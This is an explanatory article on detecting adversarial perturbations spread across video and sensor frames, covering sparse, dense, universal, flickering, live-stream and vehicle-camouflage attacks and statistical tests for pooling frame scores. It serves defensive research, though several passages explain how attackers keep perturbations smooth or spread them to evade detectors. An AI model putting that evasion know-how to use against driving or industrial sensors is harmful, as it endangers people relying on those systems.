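# Detecting Adversarial Perturbations Spread Across the Frames of a Sensor Stream

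## What a detector of perturbed sequences has to decide

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a machine-learning model's input, usually too small for a person to notice, that an attacker has designed to make the model err. In the classic case, an altered photograph looks the same to a person, but an image classifier gives it a new label. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies these cases as evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters the input to a model in use without changing the model itself. Early examples fooled spam filters in 2004, and by 2013 researchers had found them for deep neural networks.

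Cameras, laser scanners and industrial sensors produce a continuous stream of frames. A frame is the data from one time step, either a video image, a lidar scan or a vector of sensor readings. An attacker who can alter the stream may change a few frames strongly (a concentrated perturbation) or many frames slightly (a spread perturbation). A detector is a program that monitors the stream and raises an alarm when it finds signs of either.

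### From one image to a sequence

An image is represented as a list x of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour in each pixel. The attacker adds a list d of the same length, and the model receives x' = x + d.

It is easiest to see why a tiny d can have such a large effect in a linear model, which multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the products. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) works through this case. If the attacker moves every input by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the total shifts by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The shift grows with n, even though no input moves by more than ε. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with ε at 0.007 and m at 0.01 the total moves by about 10.5. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that neural networks behave linearly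 enough to share this weakness, and they used an ε of 0.007 to change the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photograph. Later papers have offered other explanations, such as that models rely on features people do not use. The arithmetic still matters for video, because a model that reads 64 frames at once has 64 times as many inputs for an attacker to change.

A sequence is a finite piece of a stream, with frames x_1 to x_T and perturbations d_1 to d_T. At time t, the model receives x_t + d_t. The sequence is nominal if every d_t is zero and adversarial if at least one is nonzero.

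The d_t can be the same for every frame, as in *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* (2026), which adds a single d to each frame of a video. The attack in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (2020) shifts the colour of each frame by a uniform offset, so each d_t is specified by three numbers and a 64-frame perturbation by 192.

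The perturbation budget is the limit on the size of the change. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives the usual form, in which the norm of x' − x may not exceed ε. Most of the literature uses one of two norms. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it depends on how many values change as well as by how much.

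Perturbation budgets in different norms are hard to compare by eye. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2 as the customary budgets for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32-by-32 colour images. An attacker who changes every value by the full 8/255 produces a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget.

With a sequence there is one more thing to state, which is whether the budget applies to each frame or to the whole. Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, set one limit on the norm of the entire perturbation. For L-infinity the choice makes no difference: the largest change in the sequence is the largest change in any of its frames, and an attacker saves nothing by leaving frames alone. For L2 it makes a large one, because squared norms add up over time:

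‖d_1‖² + ‖d_2‖² + … + ‖d_T‖² ≤ B²

An attacker with an L2 budget of B for a 64-frame sequence can put a change of size B into one frame or a change of size B/8 into every frame. Conversely, a limit of ε on each frame allows a total change of 8ε across the sequence. A claim that a detector catches "perturbations of size ε" therefore means little unless we know whether ε applies to each frame or to the whole sequence.

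Longer series also help the attacker. Ismail Fawaz and his co-authors attacked a classifier on 85 time-series datasets, allowing the same change per reading in each, and found that short series were harder to get misclassified. The dataset with the shortest series, at 24 readings, was the second hardest to attack. They attribute this to the smaller total change the attacker could make, which fits the εmn argument.

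### What the attacker knows

In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and parameters. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. A gray-box attacker knows something in between, such as the architecture but not the parameters.

Published experiments with a detector often give the attacker full knowledge of either the target network or the detector, and none of the other. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, gave their attacker every parameter of the game-playing network under attack but kept the detector secret. NIST's definition of white-box also includes adaptive attackers, who know the defences and design around them, so the experiment was only partly white-box by that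 standard. Its detection results apply to an attacker who is not trying to avoid detection.

### A driving camera

The running example is a car with a forward camera that delivers 20 frames a second. A detector examines the stream in windows of 64 frames, or 3.2 seconds, during which the car travels about 44 metres at 50 kilometres an hour.

The frame rate comes from *AD²* by Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), who attacked two driving systems in the CARLA simulator. One of their attacks adds ghost objects to the camera image within an L-infinity budget. At their smaller budget of 4, applied to every frame, the driving score of one system, Transfuser, fell from 100 to 23.4. This score multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and traffic offences. The other system, Interfuser, which has a separate safety controller, fell only from 74.2 to 70. Both results come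 from a single 1,130-metre route, so the small drop may be noise, though the large one is less likely to be.

### Three decisions

"Is the camera under attack?" could mean at least three things.

A detector might have to decide whether a particular frame is perturbed. The detector that Sahu and colleagues built does this. It takes the current and previous frames from three cameras and labels the current one as benign or as one of three attacks. It labelled all 4,450 test cases correctly, though the test attacks were the same three it had trained on.

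A detector may instead have to decide whether there is a perturbation anywhere in a window. *USAD* (2026) includes an experiment of this kind on videos of human actions. The test takes 40 frames from an attacked clip and 40 clean frames from the same class of action, measures the distance between the two sets, and checks whether randomly reshuffling frames between them would often produce a distance as large. On two classes of video, it detected 81.5% of the attacked clips with no false alarms. The result applies to the whole clip and does not identify which frames the attacker changed.

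In the third reading, the detector must decide whether an attack has begun in the stream. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes observations that follow one distribution up to an unknown moment, the change-point, and another distribution after it. The detector sees the observations one at a time and must choose when to stop and raise the alarm.

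The same detector can do well on one of these decisions and badly on another. Suppose an attack on a 64-frame window starts at frame 41 and continues to the end, and a frame-by-frame check flags frames 12, 45 and 58. A single flag is enough to raise an alarm.

| Decision | Truth | Detector's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is this frame perturbed? | Frames 41 to 64 are | Frames 12, 45 and 58 are: 22 misses, one false alarm |
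| Is this window perturbed? | Yes | Yes |
| Has an attack begun? | Yes, at frame 41 | Yes, at frame 12: a false alarm |

The window verdict is correct, but the stream and frame decisions are poor. The alarm came 1.45 seconds before the attack started. If the detector needs two flags to raise an alarm, the alarm comes at frame 45, a fifth of a second after the attack starts. The stream decision is then correct too, though partly by luck, since one of the two flags was the mistake at frame 12. The frame decisions do not improve, and 22 of the 24 perturbed frames still pass as clean.

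### Counting the errors

The false-alarm rate is how often nominal data trigger an alarm, and the detection rate is the share of perturbed frames or windows that the detector catches. Both need a unit, and anyone who has to deal with the alarms will want the false-alarm rate per hour of driving. In *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data*, Kaur, Kantaros and colleagues (2023) worked with photographs of traffic signs, some of them carrying stickers designed to fool a classifier. At the threshold they chose, their single-image detector caught 80% of the attacked images and wrongly flagged 19% of the clean ones. On the driving camera, a rate of 19% per frame would mean almost four false flags in every second of nominal driving and about 12 in every window, so if one flag were enough to trigger the alarm, it would sound almost constantly. Kaur and colleagues instead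 take a majority vote over recent frames.

Lowering the threshold catches more perturbed items but also flags more nominal ones. The AUC is the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen perturbed item scores higher than a randomly chosen nominal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The traffic-sign detector had an AUC of 0.894. A rival that Kaur and colleagues tested had an AUC of 0.812, and to catch the same 80% of attacks it had to flag about 45% of clean images. They ran it at a stricter threshold, where it caught 50% of attacks and wrongly flagged 8% of clean images.

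An AUC computed from single frames does not depend on the order of the frames, so it cannot show how soon a detector raises an alarm. Detection delay measures this as the time from the first perturbed frame to the alarm, but it is meaningful only alongside a limit on false alarms. As *Minimum Delay Object Detection From Video* (2019) points out, without such a limit the best rule is to declare a detection on the first frame.

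Xie and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between delay and false alarms with simulated random noise that has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that moves from 0 to 0.1 at sample 500. The shift is too small to see in a plot of the samples. They apply a CUSUM test, which keeps a running total of the evidence for a change and never lets that total fall below zero. With a threshold of 2, the test raises the alarm 60 samples after the change, but with a threshold of 1 it gives a false alarm at sample 112. These results come from a single run, so the 60-sample delay is not an average. At 20 frames a second, that delay would be three seconds, nearly a whole window.

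### Robust models, faults and bad weather

Detection is one of two broad responses to adversarial perturbations. The other is to make the model itself robust, most often by adversarial training, which adds perturbed examples with their correct labels to the training data. This helps, but it usually lowers accuracy on clean images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) evaluated one of the better robust classifiers, which labels 79.7% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly and 62.3% under a strong attack with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. Bunzel compared 30 robust ImageNet models with ordinary ones of matching architecture and found that the robust models were, on average, 8.5 percentage points less accurate on clean images. *Position* (2025), a critique of the research field, counts robustness to small perturbations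 among the "toy" problems on which a decade of work has made slow progress.

A detector doesn't change the model's accuracy, but it does raise false alarms. Kaur and colleagues regard detectors and robust models as complementary, since a detector can check the input of any model, robust or not. NIST cites work showing that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as building a model that withstands them.

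The detector also has to tell an attack from everything else that makes sensor data look odd. A nominal sequence includes ordinary noise, weather and faults, so an alarm set off by fog is a false alarm. *DRIVE-C* (2026), a collection of driving video, applies 12 kinds of degradation, none involving an attacker, at five severities to clips from ten types of scene. *Safety2Drive* (2025), a set of driving tests, separates 20 natural corruptions, including snow, strong sunlight and sensor noise, from adversarial attacks.

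How unusual a frame looks is a poor guide to which category it belongs in. Sahu and colleagues tried a general anomaly detector on their attacked frames. It caught every frame from an attack that blurs the image, but none from an attack that adds ghost objects under a small perturbation budget. Cameras on moving cars also produce motion blur without any attack, so such a detector would probably raise alarms on rough roads and miss the subtle attack.

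Sensors in industrial control systems (ICS) pose the same difficulty. According to *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (2020), most detectors of sensor attacks cannot distinguish an attack from a faulty reading. The paper's example of a passing fault is a GPS receiver that reports wrong positions inside a tunnel. *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks* (2023) stresses that the distinction matters because faults and attacks need different remedies. A mechanic can replace a broken camera, but a new camera won't protect the images from an attacker who has access to the data link.

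### From frame score to response

Most of the detectors discussed so far share a four-stage pipeline. The first stage scores how suspicious each frame looks. For example, Lin and colleagues predict the current frame from earlier ones and measure how differently the game-playing network would act on the predicted and observed frames. The second stage pools the scores over time into one statistic, such as a sum, a maximum, a count of votes or a running total, though Lin and colleagues skip this stage and judge each frame by itself. The third stage compares the result with a threshold, and the fourth responds to the alarm. The response determines which of the three decisions has to be right. Lin and colleagues let the network act on the predicted frame in place of the suspect one, so they need a decision on every frame. Sahu and colleagues suggest bringing the car to a safe halt, which only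 requires knowing soon, and with few false alarms, that an attack has begun.

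## How attacks on video and sensor data use time

A frame score is useful only if the attack changes what the score measures. The traces an attack leaves depend on which frames the attacker chooses to perturb, how they vary the perturbation from frame to frame, and when they start it.

### Strong changes to a few frames

A sparse attack leaves most frames untouched. Wei, Zhu and Su (2018), in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, attacked networks that label the action in a video, such as a baby crawling. Their method searches for a perturbation that produces a wrong label while keeping the L2,1 norm small. This norm is the sum of the L2 norms of the individual frames' perturbations:

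‖d‖₂,₁ = ‖d_1‖ + ‖d_2‖ + … + ‖d_T‖

For a fixed L2 norm, spreading a perturbation evenly over more frames increases its L2,1 norm. A perturbation with L2 norm B has an L2,1 norm of B if it is all in one frame, but 8B if it is spread over 64 frames with B/8 in each. Minimising the L2,1 norm therefore pushes the perturbation into few frames.

Wei and his co-authors then restricted the attack to the first frames of 40-frame videos and measured its visibility by the mean absolute change per pixel.

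| Frames perturbed | Videos mislabelled | Mean change per pixel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 100% | 0.07 |
| 8 | 100% | 0.61 |
| 4 | 91.8% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 59.7% | 1.93 |

Attacking eight frames worked as well as attacking 40, but the mean change was about nine times as large. Attacking a single frame still succeeded on more than half the videos.

One frame can have this much effect because the networks are recurrent. A recurrent network reads frames in order and updates an internal state using the previous state and the new frame. A perturbation in frame 1 corrupts the state, and the corrupted state feeds into the update at frame 2, even if frame 2 is clean. The error does fade. In one example with eight perturbed frames, the network again labeled the last four frames of the video correctly. Memory also affects how vulnerable a network is. When Wei and colleagues perturbed the first 20 of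 40 frames, they fooled two recurrent designs with long memories on every video and a network that averages over frames on 87.3% of videos.

Altering one frame can also fool a network without recurrence. *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations* (2021) describes an attack on I3D, which processes many frames together by convolution. The attack succeeded in 99.5% to 100% of cases by altering only the most influential frame. It warps the image as well as adding noise, and its designers measured quality by an index of visual similarity instead of a norm, so the size of its changes is hard to compare with those in the table.

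A sparse attack changes one or a few frames, which may then differ a lot from their neighbours. A detector can use this difference only if it checks the right frames. If a recurrent network mislabels frame 30 because of a perturbation in frame 1, inspecting frame 30 will reveal nothing wrong.

### Separate changes to every frame

A dense attack perturbs every frame, usually with a different pattern for each frame and a cap on the change to any single value. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Pretrain to Pain*, used a cap of 8/255 against systems that find when actions start and end in long videos. Their attacker has no access to these systems' outputs or training data, but knows the public video model the developers built them on. The attack moves the public model's embedding of each frame (the list of numbers that represents the frame) away from its clean value. One target system, AdaTAD,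 fell from 53.2 to 3.1 in mean average precision, a score out of 100 for finding the right actions at the right times.

Part of this attack targets temporal consistency, the tendency of neighbouring nominal frames, and a model's outputs on them, to change little or predictably. An extra term in the objective rewards making the embeddings of neighbouring frames less alike. *Breaking Temporal Consistency* (Kim et al., 2023) had earlier targeted the same tendency, using image models to generate perturbations for video.

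The extra temporal term had little effect. Averaged over four target systems, precision was 9.9 under a basic version of the attack and 9.1 with the temporal term added. A different term, which compares clean and perturbed embeddings across frames, lowered precision to 1.4, and using both terms lowered it to 1.2. The temporal term probably also makes the attack easier to detect, because it pushes apart the embeddings that a consistency check would compare, so an attacker worried about detection would have good reason to drop it.

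Dense attacks can also leave a trace in the pixels. Where the scene is still, neighbouring unattacked frames differ only by sensor noise. If each frame has its own perturbation, capped at 8/255, the attack can increase that difference by as much as 16/255.

### The same pattern on every frame

An attacker can remove this trace by reusing one pattern. If every frame receives the same d, the difference between neighbouring frames is

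(x_t + d) − (x_{t−1} + d) = x_t − x_{t−1}

The perturbation cancels, except in pixels so dark or bright that the change would take them outside the valid range. A faint pattern remains, fixed on the pixel grid while the scene moves. Dirt on the lens and faulty pixels also stay fixed, so such a pattern doesn't prove an attack.

A perturbation is universal if it works on inputs the attacker has never seen. *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* applies a universal pattern, capped at 10/255, to models that outline an object throughout a video once the user has marked it in the first frame. On the DAVIS17 benchmark, the attack cut the accuracy score of SAM3, a recent segmentation model, from 92.2 to 8.4 out of 100. Perturbing only the first frame cut the score to 23.3, because the model keeps its memory of that frame for the whole video. Perturbing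 every frame except the first cut it to 9.6.

The paper also introduces three measures of how an attack develops over time. They use only valid frames, which the model segments acceptably without an attack. A valid frame counts as collapsed if the attack cuts its score by at least half.

- Latency is the position of the first collapsed frame, as a percentage of the valid frames.
- Coverage is the percentage of valid frames that collapse.
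- Delayed coverage is the same percentage for an attack that starts partway through, counted from its first perturbed frame.

When the user marked the object by its full outline, the new attack had a latency of 5.5% and a coverage of 89.2%, compared with 52.5% and 35.9% for the best earlier attack. In a 64-frame window from the driving camera, with every frame valid, those latencies would correspond to about frames 4 and 34, or 0.15 and 1.65 seconds after the attack begins, so an alarm that took 60 frames would be too late for either attack.

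Average latency can mislead because a video in which no frame collapses counts as 100%. If half the videos collapsed immediately and the other half never did, the average would be about 50%, even though no video failed halfway through. The gap between the two attacks also depends on how the user marks the object. When the user marked it with a single point instead of an outline, the earlier attack already had a latency of 10.4% and a coverage of 85.1%, compared with 2.2% and 90.3% for the new one.

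Delayed coverage is the most relevant of the three for a stream, because an attack can begin at any time. When the object was marked by its outline and the attack started at frame 20, coverage was 88.1% for the new pattern and 43.6% for the earlier one. The clean frames before the attack therefore gave the model little protection against the new pattern.

### Flickering colour

A flickering attack applies the same colour shift to every pixel in a frame and varies that shift from frame to frame. In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, the shift is three numbers per frame, so the attacker chooses 270 numbers for a 90-frame clip. A dense attack, which can change each pixel separately, would involve about 13.5 million numbers for the same clip at 224 by 224 pixels.

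The paper constrains the flicker with two measures, both given as percentages of the full pixel range. Thickness is the average size of the colour shift, and roughness is the average change in the shift from one frame to the next. Flickers made for individual videos fooled I3D every time, with an average thickness of 1.0% and a roughness of 0.8%. A universal flicker had to be much stronger, with a thickness of 15.5% and a roughness of 15.7%, and it fooled the network on 93% of videos.

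At that strength, much of the damage comes from the flicker itself rather than its designed pattern. The universal flicker still fooled the network on 42% of videos when its shifts were shuffled at random across frames and colours. An alarm for strong flicker would therefore be useful even if a faulty lamp were the cause. With shifts capped at 5% of the range, the designed flicker fooled the network on 26% of videos and the shuffled one on 12%.

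A larger flicker can be harder to notice than a smaller one. For a video of a man juggling, the researchers made one flicker with minimal thickness (the size of the colour shift) and another with minimal roughness. The smooth flicker had a thickness of 7.5%, against 3.0% for the other, but they judged it less noticeable to a person because it changed more gradually. A detector that measures only thickness would rank the smooth flicker as more noticeable.

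Subtracting the mean colour from each frame removes the perturbation, except where pixel values are at the limits of their range. A score based only on edges or texture will therefore miss it. The perturbation appears in the sequence of mean colours, but that sequence also changes when a car enters a tunnel or passes under street lamps.

The researchers reproduced the attack in a room with a coloured lamp. The network's label changed only after a lag, because the network bases each prediction on the last 90 frames and its buffer took time to fill with altered ones. A detector that tracks the mean colour of each frame could raise an alarm during that lag.

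### Attacks on a live stream

Many of these attacks assume that the attacker has the whole clip and knows where it starts. Li, Neupane and colleagues (2019) studied attacks on live streams in *Stealthy Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*. Their target was C3D, a network that labels actions from 16 consecutive frames at a time. The attacker knows the network and its training data but cannot see future frames or tell where each 16-frame clip begins. The attacker wants to hide one kind of action while leaving the labels of all others correct.

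An attacker who cannot see future frames can compute a universal perturbation in advance and add it to whatever the camera records. Not knowing where the network's clips begin is a harder problem. Suppose the attacker repeats a 16-frame perturbation, p_1 to p_16. If the network's clip starts eight frames late, it contains p_9 to p_16 followed by p_1 to p_8, an order the attacker did not design for.

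This misalignment weakens an ordinary attack. When Li and his co-authors aligned their perturbation with the clips, it hid the target action, applying lipstick, in 84.5% of cases. The rate fell to an average of 68.3% over all 16 possible offsets. They then optimised a perturbation to work under every cyclic shift, which averaged 84%. The improvement was larger on a dataset of hand gestures, where the average for one gesture rose from 52.4% to 85.1%.

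Preserving the labels of other actions makes the attack harder to detect, because a sudden run of strange labels would reveal it. A universal perturbation without this constraint left only 45.2% of the other actions correctly labelled. Archery was labelled "swing", and a crawling baby was labelled "cutting in kitchen". With the constraint and aligned clips, 88.0% kept their correct labels, close to the 91.8% that C3D achieves without an attack. Monitoring how often each label occurs would therefore reveal much less.

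Li and colleagues also tried the same pattern on every frame, which makes alignment irrelevant. For a hand sliding to the right, it succeeded in 84.6% of cases, almost as often as the 16-frame perturbation. For a shaking hand, it succeeded in 70.9% of cases, compared with 79.0% for the 16-frame perturbation. They attribute this to the fact that no other gesture has a similar motion, so the attacker has to disturb the motion itself.

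The flickering attack performs modestly worse without synchronisation. Its success rate against I3D dropped from 93% to 83%, and the average thickness of its perturbation rose from 15.5% to 18.0%.

Repetition also leaves a trace. A perturbation that repeats every 16 frames cancels when a detector subtracts the frame from 16 steps earlier, but generally not when it subtracts the previous frame. The difference between the two results may be small. In the lipstick experiment, the 16 patterns looked much alike, so that attack would resemble one fixed pattern.

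### False motion that looks real

Systems that track objects over time can often tolerate a brief error. If a car's estimated position jumps sideways in one frame and returns in the next, the tracking software may treat the jump as noise. An attacker who wants to influence driving therefore has reason to make the error change from frame to frame as real motion would.

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, did this with a fixed camouflage pattern on another vehicle. As the two vehicles move relative to each other, the attacked car's cameras view the pattern from different angles, which changes its effect on the object detector. The goal is to make the camouflaged vehicle's estimated position drift steadily towards the attacked car's path, as if it were cutting in. The pattern must stay on the bodywork, use printable colours and leave the vehicle recognisable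 to the detector, but it does not need to have a small norm.

In the main tests, the estimated position was off by an average of 0.12, 0.29 and 0.52 metres in three successive frames. The error grew at every step in 71% of cases. Two simulated driving pipelines braked hard, at 3 metres per second squared or more, in 55% and 62% of cases.

Further tests on one detector suggest that steady growth in the error matters as well as its size. When Ju and his co-authors removed the part of the objective that rewards even steps, the final error averaged 0.51 metres and one pipeline braked hard in 27% of cases. Another version, optimised without random variations in the vehicle's pose, had a smaller final error of 0.43 metres, yet the same pipeline braked hard in 47% of cases. The complete attack produced a final error of 0.68 metres and hard braking in 58% of cases.

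These figures come from simulated tracking and planning on recorded driving scenes with the camouflage rendered in, so the effect on a real road could differ. A pattern optimised for one detector produced a final error of at most 0.13 metres on another, so the attack would be much less effective if the attacker had to guess which detector a car uses.

A test for sudden jumps in position would probably miss the false drift, because Ju and colleagues optimised it to be smooth. The camouflage is in plain view and strongly changes the vehicle's appearance, so it may be quite conspicuous. But a detector built to find faint noise across the whole image would not necessarily flag unusual paintwork.

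### Beam-loss readings at CERN

The same issues arise in sensor data without images. At CERN's Large Hadron Collider, crystal collimators steer stray particles out of the beam and into an absorber. To align a crystal, operators rotate it while two monitors record particle losses, and a neural network classifies a sliding window of the readings. Each pair of readings corresponds to a video frame. The label "channeling" means the crystal is steering the particles correctly.

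*Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) restricted perturbations to plausible sensor noise. A shared component can shift both channels together, as beam fluctuations would, by up to 10% of each channel's standard deviation. A separate component can shift each channel by up to another 2%.

Overlapping windows also constrain the attacker. Each new reading moves the window forward by one step, and a perturbed reading keeps the same value in every window that contains it. A perturbation that causes a wrong label in one window may therefore fail in the next, and an operator who follows the trend would probably dismiss an isolated wrong label.

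Fink and his co-authors tested whether one consistent perturbation could cause a longer error. On a recorded scan, they used it to change the labels of windows 190 to 205 from "channeling" to "partial well", an undesirable alignment, without changing the labels of the other windows. The probabilities changed smoothly, so the false result had no abrupt jump at its edges. The test covered only one scan and gives no success rate, but it shows that an attack confined to a short stretch of time can still mislead someone who watches the trend.

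The deployed system rescales every window to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before classifying it, and pads short windows with zeros. In single-window tests by Fink and colleagues, a standard attack that altered the data after these steps appeared to leave only 9.5% of windows with a stable label, but many of the perturbed inputs could not have come from real readings. When the team checked the results against the real pipeline and noise limits, 76.7% of the windows kept their labels. A detector tested on the unchecked inputs could appear effective only because it had learned to recognize impossible data.

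### The traces compared

| Attack type | Frames touched | Change per frame | Visible trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse | One or a few | Often strong | A frame that differs from its neighbours; errors can continue on clean frames |
| Dense, separate patterns | All | Small change to each value | Extra differences between neighbouring frames, clearest in still areas |
| One pattern reused | All, or all from the start of the attack | The same small pattern | A faint pattern fixed on the pixel grid; cancels when subtracting neighbouring frames |
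| Flickering | All | One uniform colour shift | An unusual sequence of mean colours; edges and texture unchanged |
| Shift-proof pattern for live streams | All | Small pattern from a repeating cycle | Repetition at the length of the cycle; few wrong labels on other events |
| Vehicle camouflage | All that show the vehicle | Strong, but only on the bodywork | Unusual paintwork; a smooth false drift in estimated position |
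| Correlated sensor noise | Readings in the targeted windows | Up to 12% of each channel's standard deviation | Small shifts common to both channels; a smooth run of wrong labels |

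## Why small changes across many frames are hard to catch

Many of the traces in the table above are faint in any single frame. A detector that examines 64 frames at once can combine the evidence from all of them, so spreading a perturbation may help the detector more than the attacker. We can use a simple model to work out when this happens.

### Two attacks of equal energy

Suppose the scores of nominal frames are independent draws from N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an attack only shifts the mean score of the frames it perturbs. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) studies this model for problems such as detecting a bioweapon early, when symptoms have risen slightly in a few districts and nobody knows which.

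One attack shifts a single frame's score by 4, and another shifts all 64 frames' scores by 0.5. Both have an L2 energy (the sum of the squared shifts) of 16, since 4² = 16 and 64 × 0.5² = 16. The detector may raise a false alarm in 1% of nominal windows.

A detector that judges frames one at a time, and sounds the alarm if any score exceeds a threshold c, is in effect comparing the maximum score with c. It stays silent on a nominal window only if all 64 scores fall below c. If Φ(c) is the probability that one N(0,1) draw falls below c, the threshold must satisfy

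Φ(c)^64 = 0.99

which gives Φ(c) = 0.99984 and c = 3.60.

In the first attack, the perturbed frame's score is centred on 4 and exceeds the threshold of 3.60 about 65% of the time. The other 63 frames occasionally exceed it by chance, which raises the detection rate to 66%. In the second attack, each frame's score is centred on 0.5, so it must land 3.10 above its mean to reach the threshold, which happens with probability 0.00096. The chance that at least one of the 64 frames exceeds the threshold is 1 − (1 − 0.00096)^64, or 6%.

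If the detector adds up the 64 independent scores, their sum has a standard deviation of √64 = 8 on nominal windows. Dividing the sum by 8 gives a statistic that is again N(0,1) on those windows, with a 1% threshold of 2.33. The first attack shifts this statistic by 4/8 = 0.5, and the detector catches it 3% of the time. The second shifts it by 64 × 0.5/8 = 4, and the detector catches it 95% of the time.

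So the choice of pooling decides which attack gets through. A designer could run both tests with a 0.5% false-alarm rate each. The pair would still catch at least 59% of the first attack and 92% of the second, which looks like a cheap fix until the attacker picks something in between. Shifting eight frames by 1.41 also has an energy of 16, and neither test does well against it:

| Pooled statistic | One frame, shift 4 | Eight frames, shift 1.41 | All 64 frames, shift 0.5 |
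| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 66% | 12% | 6% |
| Normalised sum | 3% | 18% | 95% |
| Sum of squared scores | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Sum over the perturbed frames only | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The sum of squares responds only to the energy, so it treats all three attacks alike, and it detects all of them poorly. The last row is for a detector that is given the frames the attacker perturbed. Dworetzky and Fridrich (2025), in *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography*, give the general version, in which the most powerful test multiplies each score by the shift expected in that frame and adds up the products. The power of this test depends only on the sum of squared shifts, so spreading the same energy over more frames doesn't make the attack harder to detect. The gap between the last row and the others is the detection power lost by not knowing which frames were perturbed.

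Donoho and Jin analyse a statistic called higher criticism for the middle column, where the detector knows neither how many frames the attacker perturbed nor by how much. It counts the scores above each of many cut-offs, subtracts the number expected by chance, divides by the standard deviation of the count, and takes the largest result. The name comes from a story the statistician John Tukey told his students, in which a psychologist is proud that 11 of 250 tests are significant at the 5% level until a colleague points out that chance alone would give 12.5. Donoho and Jin prove that, as the number of scores n grows, higher criticism succeeds wherever the best possible test would, even if that test uses the true number and size of the shifts. The maximum score matches this only if the attacker perturbs no more than about n^(1/4) frames, which is about three frames out of 64.

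These results are for very large n, and 64 is not very large. The same theory predicts that the maximum can detect eight shifted frames in 64 once the shift passes about 0.84, but at the table's shift of 1.41 it still misses 88% of the windows.

### When neighbouring scores are alike

Independence between frame scores is the assumption that video is most likely to violate. For example, the score might be each frame's mean brightness, which is a natural choice for detecting flickering colour. If one frame is brighter than usual, the next probably is too.

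The AR(1) model describes this kind of dependence with one number, ρ, the correlation between neighbouring scores:

s_t = ρ s_{t−1} + √(1 − ρ²) e_t

Here the e_t are independent N(0,1) draws, and the square root keeps the standard deviation of every score at 1. Let ρ be 0.9.

The scores now drift together, so their sum varies much more. Its variance is 64 + 2 × (63 × 0.9 + 62 × 0.9² + … + 1 × 0.9^63), or about 1,036, and its standard deviation is 32.2 instead of 8. A constant shift of 0.5 still adds 32 to the sum, but that is now just under one standard deviation instead of four, so the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate falls from 95% to 9%. Keeping the threshold for independent scores would cause false alarms in 28% of nominal windows.

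A cleverer statistic barely helps. The detector can remove the correlation by predicting each score from the last one and keeping the residual, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1:

r_t = (s_t − 0.9 s_{t−1}) / 0.436

The residuals of a nominal sequence are independent again. But the subtraction cancels most of a constant shift of 0.5, leaving (0.5 − 0.45)/0.436 = 0.11 in each residual after the first. The best possible test, which is given the exact shift, catches 10% of these attacks.

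If the shift alternates between +0.5 and −0.5, the same subtraction amplifies it, and each residual moves by (0.5 + 0.45)/0.436 = 2.18. The sum of the 64 squared residuals averages 64 with a standard deviation of 11 on nominal windows, and averages about 363 under this attack. The detector would catch the attack almost every time without knowing the pattern of signs. The attack would not show up in the plain sum of the scores, because the positive and negative shifts cancel.

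Smooth perturbations are harder to find than jittery ones because nominal scores already drift slowly but seldom jump back and forth. At ρ = 0.9, shifts that take longer than about 14 frames to complete a cycle (0.7 seconds on the driving camera) are harder to detect than they would be among independent scores, and faster shifts are easier. The smooth flicker on the juggling video, which its designers judged less noticeable to people despite its larger colour shifts, would probably also be the harder one for a detector that tracks mean colour.

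Correlated noise can make a perturbation easier or harder to detect, depending on how the perturbation is spread across frames. Hall and Jin (2009), in *Innovated higher criticism for detecting sparse signals in correlated noise*, consider rare shifts at scattered positions and find that independent noise is the hardest case. Removing the correlation makes these shifts stand out more. For example, a shift of 4 on a single frame becomes 9.2 in that frame's residual, far above any sensible threshold. Enikeeva, Munk and colleagues (2019), in *Bump detection in the presence of dependency*, study a shift across a run of consecutive positions and find that positive correlation makes it much harder to detect. Hall and Jin explain their own result with an extreme case, in which perfectly correlated noise is constant and so easy to subtract, but the same subtraction would also remove a constant perturbation.

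Enikeeva and her co-authors consider a bump, a shift that holds steady over a run of readings. In AR(1) noise, the smallest detectable bump is √((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) times as large as in independent noise. This factor is 2.38 at ρ = 0.7 and 4.36 at ρ = 0.9, but 0.42 at ρ = −0.7, so negative correlation makes bumps easier to detect. For a bump of a given height, a detector needs about six times as many readings at ρ = 0.7 as with independent noise. A bump is harder to detect when the noise varies more over long stretches, and dependence doesn't always increase that variation. They give an example of dependent noise in which a bump is exactly as hard to find as in independent noise.

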